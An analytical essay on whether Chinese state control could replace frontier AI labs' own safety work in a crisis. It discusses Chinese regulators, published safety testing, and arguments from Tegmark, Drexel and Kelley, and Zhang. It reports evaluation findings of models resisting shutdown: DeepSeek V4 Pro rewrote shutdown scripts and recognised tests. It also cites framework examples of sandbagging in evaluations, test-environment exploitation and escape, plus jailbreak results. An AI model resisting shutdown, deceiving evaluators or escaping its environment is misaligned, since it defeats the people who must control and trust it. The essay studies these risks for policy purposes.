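# Could Chinese state control replace company safety work in an AI crisis?

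## What company safety teams do and what the Chinese state controls

Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot build some of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI. They have published little about how these models might cause a catastrophe. They also work under the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs, taken as one system of authority. If a Chinese lab with few safety staff trained a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, or one that worked around attempts to shut it down, who would stop it?

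One view is that the Chinese state could step in during an AI crisis, so the thinness of company safety work in China matters less than it seems. The party-state could halt a lab's work, seize the company or its assets, or redirect the lab to other work. It would also have a motive to act. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, remarks that officials in Beijing have little incentive to let autonomous machines operate out of control if that threatens the party's hold on power. Some skeptics reply that party control would fail in a crisis, or even add to the danger. Others reply that the state could use its power well only with the information and tools that a company's own safety staff produce.

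People disagree about whether Chinese state control could replace company safety work in an AI crisis, a situation in which an AI system is causing, or is about to cause, harm on the scale of a major disaster. The question is hard to settle in general because "safety work" and "state control" each cover many activities, some of which overlap much more than others.

### The work of a safety team

Company safety work is whatever a developer does to find, reduce and report severe risks from its own models. Before a model exists, staff can forecast its abilities from scaling laws, the patterns that link a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Once the model exists, they run dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether it can do things that could enable a catastrophe. In July 2025 the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy,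 released a Chinese template for this work. Their framework sets "yellow lines" and "red lines" for hacking, biological threats and loss of control (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). A model that nears a yellow line needs more protection and oversight before work continues. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release.

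Company safety teams test models before launch, which is the part of their work that outsiders tend to see. They also monitor a model while it trains and while the company's own engineers use it, since it may be dangerous months before any customer has access. They read records of what the model did on long tasks, look for signs that it behaves differently when it detects a test, and withdraw its access to tools or networks if something looks wrong. To reduce hazards, they remove material on attack techniques from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or add guardrails, which are filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. They also protect the weights, the trained parameters that in effect are the model, because a thief with a copy can run it without the lab.

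Safety teams also report their findings within the company and sometimes to a government. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) records two Western commitments to notify governments. Anthropic undertook to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the company's "ASL-2" standard. Google DeepMind, less firmly, "aims to share information" with the authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated material risk. Lastly, safety staff can advise managers not to release a model or train it further. Some developers back this advice with a frontier safety policy, a written commitment made in advance to take set precautions, or to stop, at a stated level of dangerous capability. At other developers, the effect of the advice depends on which managers receive it.

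### Published safety work in China

Most of that activity leaves no public trace, so published test results have to serve as a rough proxy. The widest count comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, and covers only Chinese developers. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 releases, or 3.6%, and no safety disclosure for 813.

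Thorbecke describes the 3.6% as releases "accompanied by" a safety report, which is too generous because the 31 include releases whose results came out long after launch. Only nine releases, or 1.1%, had a result available at or before launch, and this is the relevant figure for whether testing could have informed anyone's view of a release.

The count may overstate the lack of safety work. A total of 857 models from nine companies in under six years is too high for all of them to be frontier models, so a large part must be small models and variants that few safety researchers would worry about. Companies may also test models without publishing the results. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek did this when it tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability. The count does show that outsiders, perhaps including many officials, had very little information about the companies'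 safety work.

In the autumn of 2026, after the SemiAnalysis count closed, several companies began to publish more. On November 4, Tencent launched its Hy4 model and promised to release the weights and system cards within days (Tencent, 2026). A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, test results and safeguards. According to Thorbecke, Tencent's 81-page card made it the first major Chinese AI company to include independent third-party evaluations of frontier risks. The safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI did this testing before the model's release, according to Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*. Chang (2026) reported in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity data in Hy4's training to make misuse harder.

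In the launch announcement, Tencent says Hy4 is moving into the next stage of recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI) and has already optimized the infrastructure for training smaller models. This work happens inside the company, where a filter on the public service offers no protection.

According to Thorbecke, Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The knowledge that helps an attacker break into software also helps a defender find the flaws first, so this kind of reduction also makes a model less useful to honest users.

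Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is the most informative of the new documents. DeepSeek commissioned the study and paid a fee agreed in advance, but did not review, revise or veto the findings. Concordia tested the August version of V4 Pro for hacking, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and compared it with the April version and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI. In all five areas, the August version's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open and closed models. It showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods.

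Its behavior around shutdown was worse. Without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases and so avoided being switched off; with guardrails, it did so in 12%. Concordia AI urges caution with these numbers because the model often showed signs of recognizing that it was in a test, and it is unclear whether that would raise or lower the rates. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), published a month earlier, reported a similar finding by a Chinese AI-safety group, that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring.

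Concordia also attacked the safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into dropping its restrictions, and adapted them to the model's replies. Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored between 18 and 47 points, depending on the area. But V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, run it and modify it, and nobody can make them keep the guardrails on. Stan notes that the US research group FAR.AI had already called the model's built-in safeguards brittle.

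The study is detailed, but it covers only one of a safety team's jobs. Concordia tested an August version of the model by sending inputs through its public interface and reading the outputs, and published the results in late November. Such testing cannot reveal what happened during training or in DeepSeek's internal use.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, started earlier than the others. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rated it more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some meaningful infrastructure for responding to incidents. In August, *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) described the staged release of the company's GLM-5.3 and its billion-dollar bet on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed, according to Thorbecke.

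These steps rest on two rounds of voluntary promises, which Zhang and colleagues summarize. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, pledged through a state-backed industry alliance to assess models before release and to keep testing them throughout their life. A July 2025 update added a pledge to assess misuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

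Chinese law requires some safety measures that companies elsewhere only promise to take, so a comparison of voluntary commitments alone will miss them. No Chinese company ranked in the top three of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), but its reviewers thought Chinese firms had stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators because of China's binding rules on content labeling and incident reporting, together with its voluntary national standards.

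### The bodies with authority over a lab

No single agency is in charge of dangerous AI in China. A lab in trouble could hear from any of these:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of public AI services, and providers whose models could sway public opinion must register with it and pass a security assessment before launch.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the industry ministry, oversees the technology and telecommunications sectors.
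- The National Development and Reform Commission is the central planning agency, with influence over large investments and a public voice on AI safety as officials prepare a law on the full life cycle of AI.
- The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service, and it can investigate and detain people, which the technology regulators cannot.
- TC260, the standards committee for cybersecurity, writes the AI safety frameworks and technical standards but cannot order a lab to do anything.
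- Party committees sit above government offices at every level, and many large private companies have one inside the firm.
- Local governments are the layer of the state closest to a lab, and often its patron as well.

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* argues that private companies, not the state, drive AI development in China, while local governments compete to attract and shape clusters of AI firms by offering money. DeepSeek, for example, made its breakthrough with little direct state support, The Decoder reports, and Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a government symposium only afterwards. So the party-state has plenty of authority over these companies, but that does not mean its officials are present when engineers train a model.

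China's AI rules have also mostly targeted risks other than catastrophe. The CAC's Interim Measures of August 2023 require providers to show that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect individual rights. A national standard of April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk, from content safety to service reliability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the measures mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and focus much less on catastrophe. But they see a foundation for addressing it, since regulators already require assessment before launch and set numerical thresholds in standards. State bodies have also begun to test models themselves. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests of 15 models by a government-affiliated institute, and Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large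 model risks*, reports a state-led benchmark that covers data leaks and false outputs.

Catastrophic risk is nonetheless on the official agenda. TC260's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. Zhang and colleagues find loss of control in the versions before 3.0 (September 2026), and the 2025 update made preventing it a governing principle, though Thorbecke presents the risk as an addition in 3.0.

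### What a response to a crisis requires

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response in AI. Two months earlier, a new National Emergency Response Plan had listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues explain that China's general law on emergencies divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for an event, watching for signs of it, responding and rescuing people, and rebuilding. TC260 has applied the same phases to generative AI in guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines recommend automated, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and they assign much of the work to the companies that provide the service.

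Those phases suit planning. To see where an attempt to stop a dangerous model could break down, it helps to cut the response more finely, into five steps:

1. Someone notices the danger.
2. They report it upward, to people with the power to act.
3. Those people decide to act.
4. Officials or company staff carry out the order.
5. Someone checks that it worked.

The final check is easy to forget, and whoever does it has to know what to look for. An order to halt a training run may stop the run at its data center while a copy of the weights remains on a server in another province, or while agents built on the model keep running in a customer's systems.

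The steps are harder when a crisis moves fast. In a slow crisis, weeks or months pass between the first warning and the harm. For example, a lab might find in testing, a few months before launch, that its next model gives real help with biological weapons. Officials would have time to pass a report up through several layers of bureaucracy, ministries could disagree, and leaders could ask for a second opinion. In a fast crisis there are only hours or days, and a procedure that needs three signatures may be too slow to help even if every signatory is competent and willing.

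Whether state control could replace safety work also depends on the kind of danger. Misuse means that a person uses the model to do harm. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably correct or stop. With misuse, the lab and the state are normally on the same side, so catching the culprit or cutting off the service may be enough. But if people abroad have downloaded an open-weight model, Beijing cannot remove their copies by closing the lab that made it. In a loss-of-control crisis, the system itself may interfere with the response by altering the script that should shut it down or by behaving well whenever it detects a test. The crisis may also begin while the lab is using the system internally, before there is a public service for the CAC to assess.

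Any kind of AI crisis can develop quickly or slowly. A slow loss of control, in which a company hands more of its research to models as its understanding of them declines, may be the hardest to notice because no single day looks like an emergency.

### Substitute or complement

Imagining that the party-state kept all its powers but AI companies had no safety staff shows whether state power is a substitute for company safety work or a complement to it. It is a substitute if the state would still be about as likely to stop a dangerous model, and a complement if the chance would fall sharply. In the second case, the state depends on the safety staff, even if nobody has recognized it.

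Simple arithmetic shows why the difference matters. A response works only if all five steps do, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones have succeeded:

P(success) = P(notice) × P(report) × P(decide) × P(carry out) × P(check)

In an invented example where the chance of noticing is 30% and every other chance is 90%, the whole response succeeds about 20% of the time. If the state's enforcement were perfect and it carried out every order, that would rise to about 22%, whereas doubling the chance of noticing to 60% would raise it to about 39%. If the weak point were elsewhere, such as leaders' willingness to act, better detection would help as little as perfect enforcement does here. The formula also treats each chance as something that can be improved separately, which is doubtful because a company that expects officials to seize it after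 a bad test result has a reason not to run the test.

State power could substitute for company safety work at one step and complement it at another. Cutting the electricity to a data center requires no safety researchers, but noticing that a model behaves differently under observation probably requires someone with access to its training and the skill to interpret what they see. That person need not work for the company. The state could hire its own evaluators and put inspectors inside the labs, and it might then replace company safety work, but only by learning to do the same work itself.

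## The case that the party would stop dangerous AI to protect its rule

People who expect Beijing to step in usually base their argument on what the party wants rather than on what its officials know. The party tolerates no rival center of power in China, so it would be very unlikely to tolerate an AI that became one. If that is right, it may not matter much how many safety researchers DeepSeek employs, because party leaders have the most to lose from a model that escapes human control and can have the company closed.

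### The argument and its premises

Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs:

1. The party values its monopoly on political power above economic growth.
2. AI that escapes human control would threaten that monopoly.
3. The party can coerce any company in China, and no court or election can delay it.
4. The party would therefore stop such AI, even if the company building it did nothing.

The argument does not depend on the party's goodwill. Someone who thinks the party cares nothing for human welfare can accept every step, and may find the argument more convincing for that reason.

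There is decent evidence that the party puts power first. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation from May 2026, Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on the US National Security Council, points out that Chinese regulators forbid labs to buy Nvidia chips they want, because the purchases would give Washington leverage. Officials therefore already accept somewhat slower AI progress for the sake of security, though the evidence is mixed because the ban may also help Chinese chipmakers. Gewirtz also recalls that the party left the internet giants alone at first, as long as they censored. It cracked down on the whole sector once leaders saw financial, social and political risks growing, and Gewirtz expects it to do the same with AI.

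The second premise is close to true by definition, because AI that escapes human control also escapes the party's. One of the party's fears, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, is that AI could escape human control "and therefore the party's".

But the premise covers only loss of control. Misuse threatens party rule less directly, and sometimes not at all. If a criminal abroad downloads an open-weight Chinese model and uses it against a foreign hospital, the attack does not weaken the party's hold on China. In the ChinaTalk conversation, Matt Sheehan suggests that Beijing worries less than Washington about terrorists with AI-designed weapons because it does not feel besieged by foreign terrorist groups. Gewirtz calls this a bad take and replies that no regime plans for catastrophe as intently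 as the party under Xi. But he grants that Beijing has shown relatively little concern about AI's part in chemical and biological weapons.

The third premise is hard to dispute as a claim about officials' power over companies. Whether they can use that power on a model in time is a separate question, which has to be judged from the record of forced shutdowns.

### Who makes the argument, and how far they take it

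Max Tegmark, an AI scientist who heads the Future of Life Institute, told CNBC for a December 2024 article that Washington did not need to talk Beijing out of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly, AI that can outsmart humans. He said Chinese leaders would have a reason not to build it even if the United States did not exist, "because they want to be in control". The article survives in a Newsio repost, *China’s AI balancing act*.

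Tegmark also recounted a story from Elon Musk, who reportedly told Chinese officials at a high-level meeting in early 2023 that if anyone built AGI, China "will not be controlled by the Communist Party, but by the super intelligence". According to Tegmark, the officials reacted strongly, some of them had never thought about that possibility, and China's first AI regulations came out less than a month later.

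The story is secondhand, and CNBC reported no confirmation from Musk or the Chinese foreign ministry. The detail about the regulations is the weakest part. Musk may well have alarmed some officials, but the rules are poor evidence that he did. Sheehan, in ChinaTalk, dates the first wave of Chinese AI rules to 2021, when officials were worried about recommendation algorithms, and then about deepfakes. The 2023 generative AI rules continued that work and have nothing to do with a machine taking over the country.

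Musk's own account is more modest. In *Elon Musk Warns Chinese Leaders That AI Could Take Over the Country*, Tangermann reports a July 2023 online discussion between Musk and two members of the US Congress. Musk thought his warning "did resonate" with the Chinese leadership because "No government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence." He unveiled a new AI company, xAI, the same day. Believing that AI might topple governments evidently doesn't stop a person from building it, and presumably wouldn't stop a government either. Mike Gallagher, one of the congressmen, objected that the party would use AI as an instrument of totalitarian control. If Gallagher is right, the party's desire for control also gives it a reason to want powerful AI.

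In December 2026, Thorbecke called Beijing "notoriously obsessed with control". She gave this as a further reason to take China's safety push seriously, after welcoming the companies' new testing but doubting that it would be enough.

Tegmark, Musk and Thorbecke all argue that the party has a motive to stop dangerous AI, but none of them claims that companies can do without safety work. Tegmark hopes that China and the United States will each impose national safety standards on their own companies, which would give those companies more safety work to do. A blunter version of the argument, found in online debate, contrasts an American system, where companies may do anything until the government bans it, with a Chinese one, where officials may close a company or jail its staff for going too far. People who make this argument come closest to treating company safety work as unnecessary, because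 they expect fear of punishment to restrain companies.

However, fear of punishment works through the company. A manager who could go to prison over a dangerous model needs safety staff to find out whether it is dangerous, and state control was supposed to make those staff unnecessary. Fear may also make the manager prefer not to find out.

CNBC also quoted Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, who disagreed. Schaefer would not count on Beijing to limit its own AI out of fear for party rule, because people had made the same predictions about the internet and "they all proved to be false". Schaefer expected China to try to dominate AGI while restricting what the technology may do at home.

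The internet is a good comparison, but it only partly supports Schaefer. Sheehan describes a sequence of "control, harness, govern", in which the party first brought online speech under control, then spread the technology through the economy, and then wrote laws to deal with its side effects. Sheehan sees AI following the same order and, in May 2026, placed it at the start of the last phase. The party controlled the internet without stopping it, so this history supports only the weaker conclusion that the party will try to keep AI under its control. Stopping AI is one way to do that, but using it under restrictions is more attractive as long as leaders think the restrictions work. They could check this with the internet because a censored post visibly disappears. AI is harder to check, because a model that hides its abilities during a test also appears to be under control.

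### What Chinese officials have written about losing control

The argument depends on Chinese leaders believing that runaway AI is possible, because they would not act against a threat they considered science fiction, even if it were real. The official record suggests that at least part of the party-state does believe it is possible.

The fullest evidence is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has issued each September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The first version treated loss of control as a distant possibility. Its drafters wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtained outside resources on its own, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, described the framework's treatment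 of frontier risks as substantial, while Sheehan found it "very light" on them. These assessments could both be fair, since the scenario is startling but takes up very little space.

The 2025 version made prevention a governing principle and added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come before the bid for power. It also began to propose remedies. Sheehan and Singer pick out "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and a requirement that humans keep the final decision at critical stages. A circuit breaker is available in an emergency only if the developer built it in beforehand, so this remedy assumes some safety work inside the company. When Sheehan asked people involved in the process what the new passages meant, they said that safety was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it.

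By September 2026, TC260 was describing the danger as already present. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in the preface that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, with models recursively improving themselves, and that people should be alert to whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. The preface identifies AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answer questions, as a prominent source of the risk. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

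The most striking passage comes under the heading of ordinary model defects, next to made-up answers and unreliable safeguards. TC260 warns there that a model trying to finish a task may take system permissions without authorization, get around protections, deceive its evaluators, conceal its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box headed "risks of unintended autonomous behavior" gives examples:

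- Some models received an instruction to shut down and kept working, by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models noticed that they were in an evaluation and deliberately performed worse, or covered up what they had done, to get a more favorable result.
- Some models exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it, and intruded into real systems outside.

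TC260 names no models, but the last example resembles a July 2026 incident, mentioned in the Straits Times, in which escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face. TC260 concludes that such behavior casts doubt on whether people can control or interrupt a model and whether safety evaluations are meaningful. In a later passage on cyberattacks, it adds that an agent with a legitimate task might on its own form the intention to attack and, at worst, cause a large-scale incident without warning.

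That is a frank account for a committee under China's internet regulator, but the framework has little legal weight. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview on a Hangzhou news site, Wen Yuheng, who teaches at the AI law institute of China University of Political Science and Law, describes it as guidance that regulators can use as a yardstick when they supervise companies. The framework also names innovation as the "first task" and covers loss of control alongside biased training data and emotional dependence on robots.

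In July 2026, Xi Jinping himself said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". It was his first time attending, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further in November, warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The warning did not include a call to slow down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

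Other official bodies have expressed less concern. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI could escape control but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it thought such an escape unlikely in the near term. When American AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering.

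It is also somewhat unclear whose control Xi means when he speaks of "human control", a question Lee (2026) raises in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* Lee's main evidence is an essay from that month by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who sorts the risks of AI into six categories. Chen begins with political security. He warns that hostile forces could spread forged video and run automated accounts, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader might set off unrest. He recommends stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more homegrown technology.

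On this reading, the party fears AI as a threat to its rule, much as the argument requires, but its first concern is that its enemies will use AI against it. The defenses against that are censorship and surveillance, which would not reveal that a model had learned to disable its own shutdown script.

### From wanting control to keeping it

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because leaders act on what they believe is happening, and the premises do not explain how they would realize that control was slipping. A strong motive makes them more likely to decide on a stop once they know of the danger, and coercive power makes it more likely that someone carries out the order, but neither helps anyone notice the danger. In the earlier invented example, making both the decision and the enforcement certain would raise the chance of success only from about 20% to about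 24%.

Framework 3.0 gives some idea of how officials learn about such behavior. TC260 credits the examples in its box to industry reports, so before a regulator could write about models that sabotage their shutdown scripts, somebody with access to such a model had to run the test and release the result. Framework 3.0 also objects that the makers of closed models design their safety mechanisms alone, which makes them hard for outsiders to audit. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website 央广网, quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical center under the CAC, who lists regular professional testing of guardrails among the gaps China urgently needs to fill. Testing guardrails is probably easier than finding out whether a model is hiding something, since an evaluator can attack guardrails from outside.

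Confidence in the party's control could even increase the danger. Suppose leaders will tolerate a 1% chance of disaster and believe they would catch nine out of ten dangerous models in time. They can then let development run until the chance of a dangerous model reaches 10%. If they would in fact catch only half, the chance of disaster is 5%, five times what they meant to accept. These numbers are hypothetical, but there are hints that some officials have this kind of confidence. After Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in the spring of 2026, Sheehan heard from people who deal with the Chinese bureaucracy that some officials played it down as one more cyber problem they had under control, while others seemed badly shaken. Lee also reads Chen's essay as treating security as the condition that allows AI development to continue, a view that makes better control a reason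 to go ahead.

Defenders of the argument have a good reply, which is that leaders need only be suspicious, not expert. A Politburo member who could not follow an evaluation report can still order a lab to stop, and does not have to prove anything to a judge first. In simple terms, a stop is worth ordering when

q × L > C

where q is the probability that the model is dangerous, L is the loss if it is and nobody stops it, and C is the cost of stopping. If losing power would be a thousand times worse for the party than halting a lab, a suspicion of just over 0.1% is enough. No expert could estimate a probability that finely, and on this view nobody has to. If Gewirtz is right about the party's habit of planning for the worst, its leaders are unusually well suited to acting on thin evidence.

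If leaders had such a low threshold for stopping AI, they should have acted already. Tencent made its announcement about Hy4 and recursive self-improvement about seven weeks after the framework's preface called for monitoring that trend. Either the party thinks a halt would be much more damaging than the argument assumes, or it thinks the danger is still remote, as the think tank's ranking suggests.

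A defender could answer that leaders are waiting for a reason to suspect one particular lab, since halting a single company is far less disruptive than halting an industry. That seems reasonable, and a visible accident would give them such a reason. If an agent from a known company knocked out a province's power grid, officials would know which company to close without any interpretability research, and they would probably close it before investigating. The argument from self-interest is most convincing in this case, although the harm would already have begun.

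A model that is still inside the lab and hiding what it can do gives no such signal. Officials are also likely to look for the kinds of problems they have seen before, and Lee notes that Chinese developers usually worry about breaking the rules on politically sensitive content, not about crossing some future capability threshold. Officials would visit a lab within days if its chatbot insulted the leadership. If its next model did surprisingly badly on a hacking test, they would probably be reassured, even though the model might be hiding its ability.

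## The case that party control would fail or add to the danger

Some skeptics doubt that officials would notice a dangerous model, and also think that the habits that keep the party in power, such as censoring bad news and punishing the people who report it, make disasters more likely and harder to contain. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley made the best-known version of this case in their 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*. Both worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

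### Drexel and Kelley's argument

Drexel and Kelley argue that the danger of AI accidents is "most severe in China". They are writing about large-scale harm that engineers cause unintentionally, and they set superintelligence aside. Their precedents include the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms briefly wiped out a trillion dollars of share value, and NotPetya, malware that Russia aimed at Ukraine in 2017 and that spread to computers worldwide.

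They begin with China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, arguing that a challenger usually accepts more risk than the incumbent it wants to overtake. They say haste has led to disaster in China before, citing the Great Leap Forward, whose famine killed an estimated 30 million people, and the rush into commercial satellite launches, during which a rocket hit a Chinese town in 1996.

Drexel and Kelley add that China is unusually tolerant of technological risk. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, against 35% of Americans. This is weak evidence about safety, since it measures public opinion of AI and not how carefully engineers test models. The case of He Jiankui, who secretly edited the genes of human embryos, is somewhat better evidence. Drexel and Kelley say he won praise in China until foreign outrage made the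 government turn on him.

The essay's most original argument is that "disaster amnesia" keeps safety culture weak. In the United States, news of an accident angers people, and new rules often follow. After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in Ohio in 2023, for example, state legislators began work on new safety regulations. In China, censors suppress the news. When two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, the authorities buried the wreckage. People who never hear about an accident cannot demand that companies prevent the next one, and managers who expect no consequences cut corners. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley adds that whistleblowers have essentially no protection in China, so an employee who speaks up can expect a large backlash and little effect.

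Finally, Drexel and Kelley expect the political system to turn an accident into a catastrophe, because officials protect their careers by hiding bad news from their superiors while the problem grows. They say this happened with SARS and Covid-19.

They anticipate two objections. The first is that China regulates AI more than the United States does, and they reply that many of its rules are meant only to keep companies obedient and competitive. The second is that China is behind, and they reply that its companies can copy or steal foreign models and remove the safety features. The second objection is much weaker than it was in 2023, because Chinese labs now build their own frontier models.

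Drexel has held to this view. CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which he wrote with Caleb Withers, calls the "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes starting in China perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the risk. In a later report that CNAS (2025) summarizes, he sees very limited prospects for cooperation with Beijing and urges Washington to extend its lead as far as possible. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites the 2023 essay as an example of using a supposed arms race with China to justify abandoning established risk standards. That criticism seems harsh, because the essay asks American companies to strengthen their own safety work and calls for global standards. It is a fairer criticism of the later report, which advises the United States to focus less on risks when it promotes its AI abroad.

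### What went wrong at Chernobyl

The essay opens with the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. Drexel and Kelley blame a flawed reactor, operator mistakes and "authoritarian crisis bungling", but they do not work out how much each contributed.

The reactor's design was dangerous in two ways. When its cooling water turned to steam, the nuclear reaction sped up, which made the reactor unstable at low power. And the control rods, which operators lower to slow the reaction, had graphite sections that could briefly speed it up on the way in. The crew probably set off the final surge when they pressed the emergency shutdown button in the early hours of April 26.

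The operators had put the reactor in a state where that could happen. During a safety test, they let the power fall far below the planned level, pulled out nearly all the control rods to raise it again, and disabled automatic protections that might have ended the test.

Secrecy did harm before and after the explosion. Soviet engineers had observed the control-rod effect at a plant in Lithuania in 1983, but nobody properly warned the crew at Chernobyl. After the explosion, officials took about 36 hours to begin evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat. Moscow announced the accident only on April 28, after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout.

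Drexel and Kelley therefore slightly understate their case. They say authoritarian mismanagement made an existing failure worse, but secrecy also helped cause the failure. If the operators had known what the shutdown button could do, they would probably have run the test differently or not at all.

But Chernobyl also offers some support for trusting state control. Once officials decided to act, they evacuated nearly 50,000 people from Pripyat in an afternoon, and the Soviet state later sent hundreds of thousands of workers to contain the contamination. Its coercive power worked about as well as anyone could have asked, but officials were late to use it.

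The comparison between Chernobyl and Chinese AI is also looser than the essay implies. The Soviet state designed, built, ran and inspected its own reactors in secret. China's leading AI developers are mostly private, and several release open-weight models. Chernobyl therefore seems closer to an AI lab after a state takeover than to a company like DeepSeek today.

### Why regulators do too little and then too much

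Drexel and Kelley say that autocracies respond badly but say little about how regulators' working lives lead to this. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, describes a mechanism in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The paper draws on her book *High Wire*, about the crackdown on Chinese technology companies between 2020 and 2022.

In her account, Chinese regulators depend for their jobs on the leaders who evaluate their performance, and courts do little to check the regulators. While those leaders want an industry to grow, an agency that punishes its biggest companies risks looking disloyal, so agencies do very little and problems pile up. Reports of the problems lose detail or accuracy as they pass up a long hierarchy, and by the time the leaders understand what is wrong, it is usually serious.

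The leaders then signal that they want action, which reverses every agency's incentives. Each agency now has to prove its loyalty by being tough, and it can take authority from its rivals by moving fast. Companies rarely resist, so the agencies overreach. This frightens investors and hurts growth, but news of the damage also reaches the leaders slowly. When they finally hear it, they ease off. Regulators who remember the damage become reluctant to intervene, and another lenient period begins.

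Zhang told The Wire China that the central bank had been tightening its oversight of financial technology companies since 2018, while Ant Group, which Jack Ma founded, pushed its stock market listing forward "at lightning speed". After Ma publicly attacked the regulators, the government suspended the listing two days before launch, when Ant's expected value was about $320 billion. In Hendrix's *How China Regulates Tech* (2024), a podcast interview, Zhang describes what followed. On Christmas Eve, the antitrust regulator announced in a single sentence that it was investigating Ma's other company, Alibaba. The shares fell more than 13% on the next trading day, erasing over $100 billion, many times the $2.8 billion fine that came four months later. Zhang thinks the regulators were genuinely worried about financial stability but responded in a damaging way.

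In 2024 Zhang placed AI at the start of this cycle. The CAC's first draft of the generative AI rules was strict, but within three months the ministries that favored growth won a much weaker version. The final rules cover only services open to the public, so a company can develop a model in its lab or use it internally without going through licensing. This exemption matters more for a loss-of-control crisis that begins inside a lab than anything the rules require at launch. In *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, she told Project Syndicate that a lax approach to AI today "could sow the seeds for a regulatory crisis tomorrow".

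Zhang expects Beijing to respond decisively once AI risks are "clear and present", because failing to do so would damage the party's legitimacy. This is close to the argument from self-interest. But she argues that the harm may be irreversible by the time top leaders can see its full extent.

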